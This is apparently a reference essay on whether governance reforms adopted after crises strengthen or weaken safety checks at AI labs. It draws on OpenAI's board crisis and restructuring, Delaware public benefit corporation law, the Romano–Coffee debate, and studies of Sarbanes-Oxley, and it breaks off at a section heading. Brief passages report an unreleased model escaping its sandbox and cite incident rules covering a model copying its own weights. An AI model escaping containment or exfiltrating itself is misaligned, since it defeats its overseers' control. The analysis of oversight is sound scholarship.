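# Do governance reforms adopted after crises strengthen or weaken AI safety checks?

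## What counts as a crisis, a reform and a safety check

Corporate governance determines who may make decisions in an organisation, who oversees those decisions and who can overturn them. Legislators, regulators and investors often change these arrangements after a fraud, a crash or a boardroom fight. A *governance reform* is any change in who holds these powers, whether made by law, contract, charter or board vote. At companies that build advanced AI systems, usually called AI labs, such reforms also affect *safety checks*, which are the people, bodies and rules that can delay, change or stop the development or release of a system on safety grounds.

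Suppose a lab's directors fire the chief executive but lose the fight that follows, and most of them resign. New directors arrive, lawyers redraft the charter, and the company sets up a safety committee. A year later, a member of that committee reads the test results for a new model and wants to hold it back. Can that member do so, and could a director on the old board have done so?

The history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, roughly follows this outline. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back four days later, and the company completed a restructuring in October 2025. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), it chose not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. That looks like a safety check working, but the withheld release doesn't show which check it was, because the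 public would see much the same thing whether the chief executive decided to wait or a committee forced the delay.

### Crises, and where reforms come from

A *leadership crisis* is a sudden fight over who runs a company. The usual remedy is to change the directors or the rules for choosing them. A financial collapse or fraud, such as Enron's in 2001 or the bank failures of 2008, turns attention to accounts, auditors and risk managers. A *safety incident* occurs when an AI system or other product causes harm or escapes the limits set for it, and the obvious repairs are technical.

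The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), sorts serious incidents by how quickly a company should report them. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) out of storage. The limit is ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses matter here because companies sometimes reform after them too.

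In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI reportedly paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

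The kind of crisis matters because people tend to fix what they think broke. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review of the 2023 firing blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. A reform that responds to such a finding may well change safety checks, but only as a side effect.

Reforms also differ by who makes them. A legislature can bind a whole industry. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own policy. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

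A regulator or state attorney general usually deals with one company at a time and bargains using whatever legal powers it has. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit. OpenAI said it decided to leave that nonprofit in control partly because of discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The talks with California ended in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the "California memorandum". In it, OpenAI accepted conditions so that the attorney general would not object to its restructuring.

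The third source of reforms is the company and its investors. They can adopt reforms fastest and can generally reverse their own reforms just as fast.

### How an AI lab is governed

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, which apply to OpenAI, a company's board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. The bylaws or the board determine how officers such as the chief executive are chosen. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. Whoever controls the seats on the board therefore indirectly controls who runs the company.

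*Control rights* are rights to appoint directors, veto decisions or replace managers, and whoever holds them need not have the largest share of the profits. At OpenAI, for example, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, while Microsoft held about 27% and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%.

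A nonprofit parent has no shareholders, so investors cannot vote its directors out, but they can refuse to put in more money, and employees can threaten to leave. At the time of the restructuring, every director of the Foundation also served on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who was a non-voting observer there. This overlap makes the Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors a weaker check than it seems.

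A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware authorised the form in 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors of an ordinary company owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

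That provision mostly permits directors to put safety first rather than requiring them to. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require more. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. Listing the company on a stock market would therefore lower the stake needed to sue from about $10 billion to $2 million.

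The permission does have legal force. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided on 29 July 2026, investors challenged the sale of a public benefit corporation (PBC) in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The court held that it could not review the directors' decisions under the *Revlon* standard, which focuses on getting the best price when control of an ordinary company changes hands (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026). It relied on the statutory protection described above, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The ruling thus gives good protection to directors who put safety ahead of price and, on the same reasoning, to directors who weigh the same interests and choose the money.

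Boards delegate much of their work to committees. A Delaware board committee is made up of directors and can exercise the board's powers only as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow. It can't change the bylaws. The board that created the committee can usually narrow its powers by another vote, unless another document protects it. OpenAI's *Safety and Security Committee* (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's, and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release.

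Below the board, a lab usually has a *published safety framework*, a policy describing how it identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risks. OpenAI has two. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI judges what is acceptable, and Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or his designee makes the initial judgment.

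### Six criteria for a working check

How would anyone tell whether all this machinery works? The yardstick in this reference is its own, and it has six parts:

- *Authority*: the check can delay, change or stop a release, and the people it restrains cannot simply overrule it.
- *Independence*: the people it restrains do not choose, pay or dismiss those who operate it.
- *Information*: test results and reports of incidents reach it in time, including the unwelcome ones.
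- *Resources*: it has the staff, expertise and hours to understand what it receives.
- *Durability*: the people it restrains cannot quietly weaken or abolish it.
- *Use when it was needed*: when the evidence called for intervention, somebody intervened.

Much of this is already familiar to bank supervisors. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the international committee that wrote the principles for bank governance, summarises them in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023). Under these principles, a bank's risk function needs "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board", and the board or its risk committee should approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer. The EU Code has some similar requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code's signatories must define who is responsible for managing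 serious risks and give those people appropriate resources.

*Formal authority* is the power that a document grants, and *effective authority* is what the holder can do in practice. Even formal authority is often hard to establish at AI labs. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks and found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. It also matters whether a release needs a committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee reverses the decision, because a committee's hesitation stops the release only if its consent is required.

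People who are more independent of a developer may have less information about it. The EU Code reserves the term "independent external" for people with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A paid director could hardly pass that test, and an outsider who does pass it may know little about what happens inside the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a partial solution in which auditors inside the company report directly to the board and have wide access to internal information. They concede that in-house auditors may face more doubts about independence than outside firms. Without some such channel, directors depend on what officers tell them. Delaware law protects directors who rely on officers' reports in good faith, even if those reports leave them badly informed.

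Durability is easiest to judge by comparing versions of a document. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout a set of its commitments and dropped a promise of external testing of its safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework at least makes such edits visible. It commits the company to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update and to present the update to the SSC, though neither step amounts to a veto over the change.

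Use is the hardest criterion to apply. An unused veto may have deterred reckless proposals, may never have been needed, or may have no real force. Only a case in which the evidence pointed towards stopping can show which explanation is right. The criterion guards against *symbolic adoption*, in which a company adopts a reform on paper and carries on much as before. Stelling and colleagues caution that their scores measure documents and that practice could be better or worse.

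Adding the six up into a score would be a mistake, because lacking one can undermine the others. A committee with a perfect veto but no access to test results, for example, has little basis for deciding when to use it.

### Stronger or weaker than what?

A hypothetical lab has a five-member safety panel, and any three members can block a release. After a crisis, investors propose making the panel purely advisory. The compromise is a veto that requires four votes.

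| Rule | Three members object | Four members object |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | Release stops | Release stops |
| Investors' proposal | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| Reform adopted | Release goes ahead | Release stops |

Whether the reform strengthened or weakened the panel depends on the *baseline*, the state of affairs it is compared with. The reform left the panel stronger than the investors' proposal would have, because the panel kept a veto it nearly lost. But it left the panel weaker in close cases than it was under the old rule. Those cases probably matter most, since evidence about a new model's dangers is rarely clear enough to persuade almost everyone.

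The verdict could change again if the old panel had once gathered three votes but given way within a week after the staff threatened to quit. Its effective authority would then have been weaker than its formal authority, and a four-vote veto that the chief executive and the investors have accepted might be the stronger check.

The argument over OpenAI follows this pattern. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the 2025 settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a group of critics of the restructuring, also compares the outcome with OpenAI's original proposal. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but acknowledges that the nonprofit kept its responsibility for safety.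 These judgments are compatible, because the harsher one presumably compares the outcome with what the nonprofit had before the restructuring, and the milder ones with what it might have been left with.

### Kinds of evidence

There are too few AI labs, and too few crises at them, for statistical analysis. The quantitative evidence comes from corporate law and banking, where one rule can bind thousands of firms at once, and much of it relies on two methods. A *natural experiment* compares firms affected by a rule or event with similar firms that weren't, using the unaffected firms as a guide to what would have happened anyway. If a law applied only above a certain company size, for example, a researcher could compare firms just over the line with firms just under it. An *event study* infers investors' view of a reform from how share prices moved when news of it arrived, after allowing for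 the movement of the market as a whole. It measures what investors expected for their own wealth, so a reform that made a company safer at shareholders' expense would look like a failure.

Before-and-after evaluations, common in banking, follow the same institutions across a reform, but it is hard to separate the reform's effect from everything else that changed in those years. Theory helps explain why a rule that worked in one setting might fail in another. For AI labs, the evidence consists of court records, legal texts, case reports and how the checks performed when something went wrong. Other labs serve as a rough substitute for a control group.

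## Theory: why reforms made in a crisis might succeed or fail

Legal scholars have argued for two decades about whether a crisis is a good time to write rules. The dispute began over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It grew with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American response to the banking crisis of 2008. Both sides agree that crises bring a burst of new rules and that public attention then fades, but they disagree about which does more harm.

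### The case against legislating in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is the best-known critic of the burst of rules that follows a crisis. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she argued that Congress had imposed governance rules that would do little for investors. She later generalized this argument, setting it out in four premises in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*.

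The argument starts with legislators who want to be re-elected. They find it easier to explain a new law to frightened voters than to explain waiting, so Congress acts before anyone knows quite what went wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley sat in committee for months, then passed in a rush in the summer of 2002, after the WorldCom scandal broke and with elections close.

Legislators in a hurry can't design much from scratch, so they take proposals that already exist. These come from what political scientists call *policy entrepreneurs*, advocates who promote a favourite idea for years and attach it to whatever problem comes along. Such advocates had been promoting independent audit committees long before Enron failed. Romano's most extreme example is a campaign finance law that had stalled in Congress until Enron's collapse revived it, although Enron's political donations had nothing to do with the collapse.

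Rules chosen this way will probably contain mistakes. According to Romano, Congress overlooked published research that cast doubt on its governance rules, and the business groups and accountants who might have pointed to it had lost their credibility. But even well-informed rules can fail, because firms change their behaviour in response. Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* blames the Basel accords, the international standards for bank capital, for encouraging banks everywhere to invest heavily in mortgage-backed securities before 2008. This example rather weakens the case against crisis lawmaking in particular, because specialists spent six years on the second Basel accord, with no banking crisis at home to rush them, and by Romano's own account did no better than Congress.

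The last premise is that the mistakes persist. Repealing an American statute normally takes both chambers of Congress and the president, so its defenders can save it by winning at any one stage. A costly rule can even gain new defenders. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business because it kept newcomers out.

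Romano proposes a *sunset clause*, under which a law expires on a fixed date unless the legislature passes it again. The date would be five or six years after enactment, when people should understand both the crisis and the law better. Legislators might still renew the law with little scrutiny, so it would also state the criteria for judging it. For Dodd-Frank, the criteria might include whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A funded panel of independent experts would then recommend renewal, revision or repeal, and congressional committees could not block a vote by failing to act on the recommendation.

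### How well the record fits

Romano's 2024 paper tests part of this argument on 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. It counts a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three banking crises or within two years of the crisis ending. Ten laws qualify, and those periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed important banking laws at about twice the rate of other years. The crisis-driven laws also contained more regulation, and more regulation followed them, although the effect was much weaker for one of the three crises.

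That is decent evidence that crises bring more regulation, but little evidence about whether the regulation was any good. Romano accepts that more regulation isn't necessarily bad policy. Part of the difference may also be due to who held office at the time, since *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* reports that crisis-driven laws tended to come from more liberal Congresses.

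The other fifteen laws are evidence against the view that reform happens only after a crash. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) finds that the crisis pattern is strong for American securities laws but much weaker for banking laws. The premise about ready-made proposals also has problems. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) follows seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that policy entrepreneurs rarely got their ideas enacted without substantial changes. The events that set off legislation included close elections and a bank merger as well as crises.

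Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, replied to Romano, disputing that Congress did substantial harm by legislating in haste. The test of a proposal should be whether it addresses what went wrong, and its age should not count against it. An idea that has circulated for ten years has had ten years of criticism, and may be better than anything a committee could invent in a month.

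### The case for using the crisis

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the greater danger is that reform never comes or doesn't last. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) builds on the economist Mancur Olson's work on why small groups tend to beat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule would cost ten banks $100 million each and save ten million depositors $200 each. It would save $2 billion and cost $1 billion, so it is worth having. But each bank has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any depositor will spend even a day on the matter.

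A crisis makes the public angry, and a politician can build a career on organising the public, so reforms that the industry had blocked can pass. When the anger fades, the banks are still there, and regulators write the detailed rules timidly and enforce them weakly. Eventually legislators cut the law back. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes a Dodd-Frank provision that never took effect, although Congress had not repealed it. The provision required regulators to curb bonuses that encouraged bankers to take dangerous risks. Banks objected to covering traders, who can ruin a bank as surely as executives can. Under the rule that regulators proposed in 2011, each large bank's board would have decided which employees, besides its executives, could cause a serious loss and should therefore face the restrictions.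 A bank could have exempted its traders by not naming them. Regulators never adopted even this version, and by 2018 they had dropped the project.

Coffee's theory is weakest on how long reforms last. By his own estimate, the American reforms of the 1930s lasted about half a century, while Dodd-Frank held for a few years at most. He suggests that the 1929 crash had more vivid villains, whereas few voters understand the risk of one bank's failure spreading to others. That may well be right, but a theory that allows reforms to last anywhere from a few years to fifty is hard to disprove.

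### Why the two sides disagree about sunset clauses

If Coffee is right, a sunset clause harms a reform, because it lets opponents end the reform by doing nothing once the public has stopped paying attention. Suppose a law needs the approval of two chambers and a president, and none of them can be overridden. Five years after a crisis, the banks have won over both chambers, but the president still supports the reform. The president can block repeal if the law is permanent, but if it has a sunset clause, either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it.

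Romano answers that a review with hearings and a compulsory vote would be harder for an industry to capture than an agency's less visible work. She also denies that the public is as unorganised as Coffee supposes, since unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby outside crises too, and businesses often disagree among themselves. Finally, she accuses Coffee of inconsistency for claiming both that industry captures regulators and that regulators correct bad rules. But both claims can be true, because companies lobby against whatever costs them money, and this pressure can remove pointless rules as well as valuable ones.

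There is little evidence on whether sunset reviews help. Spence and Prentice objected that Romano had offered no evidence that they do, and Coffee repeated the objection. Romano points to the American states, 35 of which passed sunset laws in the late 1970s. Studies of those states' reviews were mostly favourable but largely qualitative, and several states gave up the reviews because legislators had no time to do them.

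Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had proposed a design that avoids Coffee's objection. Congress would have to vote on a review's recommendation, but the existing programme would continue unless Congress voted to change it. Congress would still reconsider the programme, as Romano wants, but a minority could not end it by blocking its renewal.

Both sides could also be partly right, if governments overregulate after crises and deregulate too much in booms. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, compares a model with both errors to models in which one or the other dominates. McDonnell concludes that the model with both fits American history best, and that the level of regulation is roughly right over the long run.

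### Reforms that exist only on paper

Romano worries that bad rules adopted in a crisis will last, while Coffee worries that good ones will weaken over time. Research on symbolic adoption points to another failure, in which a rule is adopted but never changes what people do.

In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), the organisational researchers James Westphal and Edward Zajac followed 570 of the largest American corporations over almost two decades. Many had adopted plans that were supposed to tie the chief executive's pay to several years of results, but a substantial number of these companies made few or no awards under them. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been doing badly, which is also where shareholders had most reason to want a real constraint.

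In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), the same researchers found that investors responded well to the adoption of such plans even when companies did not use them. Announcing a plan also made more substantial reforms less likely. Event studies of governance reforms can therefore mistake symbolic reforms for real ones, because share prices react to the announcement, before anyone can know whether the company will follow through.

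### What each theory predicts

None of these scholars made predictions about AI labs, but their arguments imply some fairly specific ones about any reform that follows a crisis.

| | Romano | Coffee | Symbolic adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between reform and cause | Poor, because advocates supply old proposals | Reasonable, because the crisis frees a repair that opponents had blocked | Matches what critics demand, whether or not that was the cause |
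| Strength in year one | Strong and costly | Strong on paper, with the details already softening | Weak in practice |
| Strength in year five | Still strong, mistakes included | Much weaker | Still weak, with the text intact |
| Who gains | Policy entrepreneurs and large firms that can afford to comply | The public at first, then the industry | Managers, who win approval and keep their power |
| What would count against it | Reforms that fit the cause, or quick repair of those that don't | Strong reforms in quiet times, or firm enforcement long after attention fades | Early use of the check against management's wishes |

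Some cases fit more than one theory. A reform can have little to do with the crisis that produced it and still be a good idea. Romano correctly cites the campaign finance law as a reform unrelated to its crisis, but the law had also stalled until a scandal allowed it to pass, as Coffee would expect.

By year five, a decayed check and a symbolic one may look identical because the committee never objects to anything in either case, but the early record can distinguish them. If the committee delayed two releases in its first year and none since, despite similar evidence of danger, Coffee's explanation fits better. If it let everything through from the start, even when the evidence called for a delay, the reform was probably symbolic.

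OpenAI's reforms are too recent for the full five-year test. The five years end in November 2028 if counted from the November 2023 crisis, and in October 2030 if counted from the October 2025 restructuring. The record up to late 2026 can show whether the checks worked early on, but not whether they will last.

### When a company writes its own rules

Romano and Coffee were writing about legislatures. How much of what they say applies to a company that rewrites its own charter?

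The premises about haste and ready-made proposals apply readily to company boards. A board can change its rules over a weekend, and company lawyers have standard remedies available, such as new independent directors, an outside review or another committee. Any of these might be sensible, but a board can adopt all of them without working out why the old arrangement failed.

A board can usually reverse its own reforms, so Romano's premise that crisis legislation is hard to repeal mostly doesn't apply to them. The board can easily fix a bad internal rule, but it can also easily drop a good one. A sunset clause would make good rules even easier to lose, since directors could let a safety committee lapse without voting against it. Promises to outsiders, such as the conditions OpenAI accepted in the California memorandum, should be harder to drop than a board resolution, so Romano's warning about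 long-lived mistakes does apply to them.

Coffee argues that the European Union is slow both to adopt reforms and to reverse them because power there is so divided, whereas in America one party can sometimes push through either. By the same logic, a company controlled by one person or bloc should be able to adopt or reverse reforms even more easily. If several independent bodies must consent to a change in its charter, both should be slower, as in Europe.

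The biggest difference is in who a crisis mobilises. A bank collapse angers voters, who can remove legislators, whereas a leadership crisis at a company mobilises employees and investors. The people whom a dangerous AI system might harm are mostly outside the company and have no vote. A leadership crisis could therefore weaken safety checks just when Coffee expects reform to be strongest. A safety incident that alarms the public and brings in a regulator is much closer to the crises he has in mind.

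Whether a reform succeeds may also depend on who negotiates it. Members of Congress wrote Sarbanes-Oxley to restrain company executives, not themselves. At an AI lab, the chief executive and the investors may help settle the terms of a committee that is meant to restrain them. The result may resemble the abandoned bonus rule, which would have let each bank's board decide which of its traders to restrain. Negotiators in this position can readily concede what outsiders can see, such as a new committee or a published policy. They have more reason to fight over who appoints the members, whether a release needs the committee's consent and who can amend the rules.

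A chief executive might want a real check on their own power, whether to retain worried staff, satisfy a regulator or avoid an accident that would ruin the company. But the check will restrain them only as far as somebody else can enforce it. The success of such a reform therefore depends heavily on whether anyone negotiating it wanted a stronger check than management did, and whether that person still had any power once the deal was signed.

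## Statistical studies of Sarbanes-Oxley and independent-director rules

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships kept off its balance sheet, and went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of running costs as investments. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act four days later.

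Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that nobody could yet tell whether its benefits exceeded its costs. Some narrower questions had reasonably good answers, though mostly for small companies.

### What the Act required

Under the Act, every listed company must have an audit committee made up only of independent directors. These directors may not take fees from the company beyond their pay as directors or have any other affiliation with it. The committee, rather than management, hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. The auditor may no longer sell its audit clients certain other services, such as designing their financial computer systems. Companies may not lend money to their executives, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts.

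The most controversial part of Sarbanes-Oxley was section 404, which covers *internal controls*, the procedures a company uses to prevent theft and false records. Section 404(a) requires managers to report on whether these controls work, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to check them too. Neither specifies which controls a company must have. A 1977 law already required adequate controls. Congress expected companies to fix weak ones rather than disclose them.

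The Act also created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before 2002, a part-time board dominated by audit firms oversaw the profession. The PCAOB has five full-time members, only two of them auditors, and it sets standards for audit firms, inspects them and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the members and approves the budget. Fees on companies and audit firms fund the PCAOB, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its annual budget. By 2014 it had more than 600 staff and a budget of $180 million.

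Of the six criteria for a working check, Sarbanes-Oxley mostly addressed independence and information. It took the choice of auditor away from the managers whom the auditor checks, and it required companies to disclose weaknesses in their internal controls.

### The evidence available when Congress acted

Romano's case against the Act, beyond the theory of crisis lawmaking, relies on studies of how companies had fared with and without the practices that Congress made compulsory. Romano reviewed the research on four of the Act's rules:

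| Rule | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent audit committee | 16 | 10 found no benefit, 1 was mixed and 5 found a benefit |
| Ban on auditors selling other services | 25 | 19 found no harm from such services, at least at the largest audit firms, and 6 found some harm |
| Ban on loans to executives | 1 | Loans slightly increased executives' shareholdings |
| Certification by executives | 2 | 1 found no effect on share prices, and 1 found a rise for banks that certified early |

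Romano judged three of the five favourable studies of audit committees unreliable. A few studies found that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than making every member independent. Congress, however, made independence compulsory and required companies only to disclose whether they had an expert. A study summarised by Coates and Srinivasan similarly found that, between 1993 and 2002, share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts as directors but did not react to other appointments.

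The case against the ban on other services looks stronger. Besides the 25 studies, an expert panel had examined 126 audits in depth, including 37 in which the auditor also sold the client services other than tax work. It found no case in which those services had damaged the audit, and about a quarter in which they had helped. Coates and Srinivasan agree that the research provides little support for the ban. They add that the ban has made the question harder to study, because few companies still buy the banned services from their auditors.

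Romano concluded that the ban on loans to executives was "self-evidently a public policy error", but the evidence is much weaker than this wording suggests. In the single study, a loan that let an executive buy 100 shares raised the executive's holding by only eight shares on average. The study also didn't test whether there was a cheaper way to increase executives' shareholdings.

Counting studies can be misleading. A study may find no effect because its sample is too small to detect one, and ten such studies don't prove that the effect is zero. Companies also chose their own audit committees, which can bias the results. Romano points out that well-run companies may prefer independent experts, which would make the experts look more useful than they are. But companies with shaky accounts may also appoint independent directors to reassure investors, which would bias the results the other way.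 Separating these possibilities requires a natural experiment.

Even read generously, Romano's count applies only to the step from a mostly independent audit committee to a fully independent one. The stock exchanges had already required fully independent audit committees since 1999, with some exemptions, so Sarbanes-Oxley changed less than it seemed to. Studies of the Act therefore can't show what would happen at a company with no independent oversight.

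### Why share prices gave conflicting answers

An event study works best when investors learn about a law on a particular day and get little other important news. There were few such days in the summer of 2002. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost more than a third of its value in a year. It hit its low on 23 July, two trading days after WorldCom's bankruptcy and one day before negotiators from the two chambers of Congress reported a final bill. The market may then have recovered because investors liked the bill, because they had feared a harsher one, or because they had finished selling. Romano notes that the index had fallen back to about its July level by October, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account of the Act's effect.

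Zhang (2007), in *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, used the returns of foreign companies whose shares did not trade in the United States to estimate how American shares would have performed without the Act. By this estimate, American companies lost value around the main legislative events. Leuz (2007), in *Was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 really this costly?*, questioned whether the Act caused the losses, because other bad news, including news about war with Iraq, arrived on some of the same dates and could have hurt American shares more than foreign ones.

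Other researchers found the opposite. Jain and Rezaee (2006), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior*, found that shares rose on news that made the Act more likely to pass and fell on news that made it less likely. Li, Pincus and Rego (2008) also found gains, according to Coates and Srinivasan. The favourable studies show no clear pattern of who gained. Shares did better at companies with reliable accounts, but also at companies that had manipulated their earnings more and so had much more to fix.

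Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) reasoned that the Act would most affect companies whose own executives had fought it. They identified these companies from the comments that the SEC requested on the detailed rules after Congress passed the Act. Most investors who wrote favoured strict rules, while most executives who wrote opposed them. During the months when the Act was making its way into law, shares in the companies whose executives later opposed strict rules did better than shares in similar companies that did not lobby, and the gain did not later reverse.

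This suggests that shareholders welcomed the rules their managers resisted. The approach avoids comparing the whole American market with foreign ones, but the companies that lobbied were also larger and more profitable, and held more cash. Frightened investors may have preferred such companies that summer for reasons unrelated to the Act.

Any reform passed during a crisis will raise this difficulty, because news about the reform arrives mixed with news about the crisis. Investors in 2002 also couldn't know how regulators would apply the Act, so they were pricing guesses about rules that regulators later delayed, relaxed and, for small companies, partly abandoned.

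### The $75 million line

The best evidence comes from an exemption for small companies. Companies had to comply with section 404 starting in 2004, but the SEC let those with a *public float* under $75 million wait. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by insiders such as founders and executives. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this cutoff as a natural experiment.

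Suppose a group of companies has floats of about $70 million and another group has floats of about $80 million. They are in similar businesses, and the average company in each group pays its auditor the same amount in 2003. These figures are invented:

| | Float of $70 million, exempt | Float of $80 million, must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Average audit fee in 2003 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Average audit fee in 2004 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
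| Increase | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Audit fees rose by $500,000 each at the larger companies, which had to comply with section 404. They also rose by $100,000 at companies to which section 404 did not apply, perhaps because auditors had become more careful after Enron. The larger companies would presumably have seen that $100,000 increase anyway, so the best estimate of the rule's effect is $400,000.

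The argument works because companies with floats of $70 million and $80 million were otherwise much alike. They faced the same economy, investor anxiety and press coverage. The threshold also determined how quickly a company had to file its annual report, but an earlier deadline is unlikely to explain a doubling of audit fees.

According to figures in CFO magazine, fees at companies that had to comply with section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley rose from $5.1 billion in the last year before compliance to $8.5 billion in the second year of compliance. The head of Audit Analytics, the research firm behind the figures, said section 404 was not the only cause of the increases blamed on it, because fees had also risen at exempt companies.

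Iliev estimated that section 404 raised audit fees by 86%. For an average company, worth some $135 million, the increase was about $528,000, or about 0.4% of its value in a single year. The rule also led complying companies to report earnings more cautiously, as Congress wanted. On balance, though, compliance reduced the market value of small companies, and shares in exempt companies rose when the SEC extended the deadline.

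These results may not apply to companies as large as Enron, which was worth more than $60 billion at its peak. The comparison depends on companies near the size threshold for section 404, and no company of Enron's size was exempt, so there was no similar group to compare the largest companies with. Large companies can also spread the fixed cost of an audit over far more revenue. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that, among companies that filed control reports in 2004, the median audit fee was 1.14% of revenue for those worth less than $75 million and 0.13% for those worth more than $1 billion.

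The estimate is also for the first year, when companies and auditors were still learning. Coates and Srinivasan report that the thousand largest companies spent an average of $5.9 million each that year, and that costs fell by 15% to 40% the next. In 2007 the PCAOB let auditors concentrate on the controls that mattered most and rely more on other people's work. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of about $350,000 for the auditor's check, less than Iliev's figure for companies that were mostly far smaller.

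Companies can also change which side of the line they are on. Some kept their floats below $75 million by investing less, paying out more cash to shareholders or reducing the number of shares in outsiders' hands. If many of the companies just under the line worked to stay there, they are no longer a fair comparison for those just above it. Researchers can reduce this problem by sorting companies by the floats they had before anyone knew about the exemption. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*, instead used the crowding below the line to estimate the rule's cost, since companies will go to more trouble to avoid a rule that costs them more.

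### Did the Act make companies timid?

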